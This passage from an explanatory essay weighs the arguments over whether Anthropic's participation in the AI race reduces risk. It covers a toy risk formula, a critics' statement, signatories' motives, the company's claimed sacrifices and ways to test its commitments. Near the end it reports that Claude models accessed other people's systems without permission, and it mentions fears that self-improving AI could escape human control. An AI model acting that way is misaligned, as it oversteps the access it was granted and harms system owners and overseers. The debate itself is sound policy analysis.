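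$$s\,\big[\,q\,c+(1-q)\,d\,\big] < d$$

With *d* at 20%, *c* at 10% and an even chance of leading, the bracket is 15%, so joining helps as long as the extra competition raises the risk by less than a third. If the careful company is only slightly better, with *c* at 18%, the bracket is 19%, and an increase of little more than 5% makes joining harmful. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree on the danger disagree about Anthropic. Someone who thinks it is far more careful than its rivals can accept a lot of acceleration.

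Critics dispute most of the premises. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) focuses on the gap between the company's reputation and its conduct. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the supporting charges that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic's filing with the financial regulator describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, and in September Claude produced more than 90% of the company's code.

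Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and boast to investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage" (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). If he is right, they are warning the public about the same technology they promote to investors, and the fifth premise looks weak. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Much of that will probably be spent on computing power, which bears on the fourth premise, though some of the investors would otherwise have given their money to a rival.

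The statement had at least 80 signatories at launch and more than 1,000 six days later, including Nobel laureates, but they did not all sign for the same reason. Exame points out that the text is an accusation about Anthropic's conduct, not a technical test of its models, and that Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of the movement for faster AI, signed it. Someone who wants AI to spread freely can object to one company's grasp for power without fearing extinction. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

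An older objection is that Anthropic sets a bad example. In a 2025 debate, the commentator Liron Shapira said that when a company so worried about safety builds AI, it makes doing so look acceptable for anybody (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and argued the other side, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Both thought the company's fear was sincere.

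Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made. The company supported a Californian safety law in 2025, filtered its models heavily for biology, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to Chinese companies, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. It also clashed with the US government over limits on military use of its models, and that dispute is still in court. Thezvi accepted that these were large sacrifices but thought that other considerations had forced some of them. The list is good evidence for the third premise but weaker evidence for the fifth, because none of these choices required Anthropic to fall behind, and by Calvin's account the company commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

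Several observations could settle parts of the dispute. The race to the top depends on rivals copying the careful company. They copied its safety framework within eight months, and Altman copied the promise of embedded evaluators within a day. Companies can also copy each other in loosening commitments, and OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision each loosened one on the grounds that competitors might not keep theirs. Incidents could also show how careful each company is. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. These counts can't be compared yet, since a company that searches harder finds more. Auditors could compare the companies properly by applying one test to all six signatories of the accord.

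The fifth premise is the simplest to test, but only a company in the lead can test it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and spent three of them on alignment while a competitor caught up, its critics would have to concede a good deal. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders would have known in advance when to expect such a pause. Under the 2026 version the company decides for itself, so an observer who sees no pause cannot tell whether the danger was low or the promise was empty.
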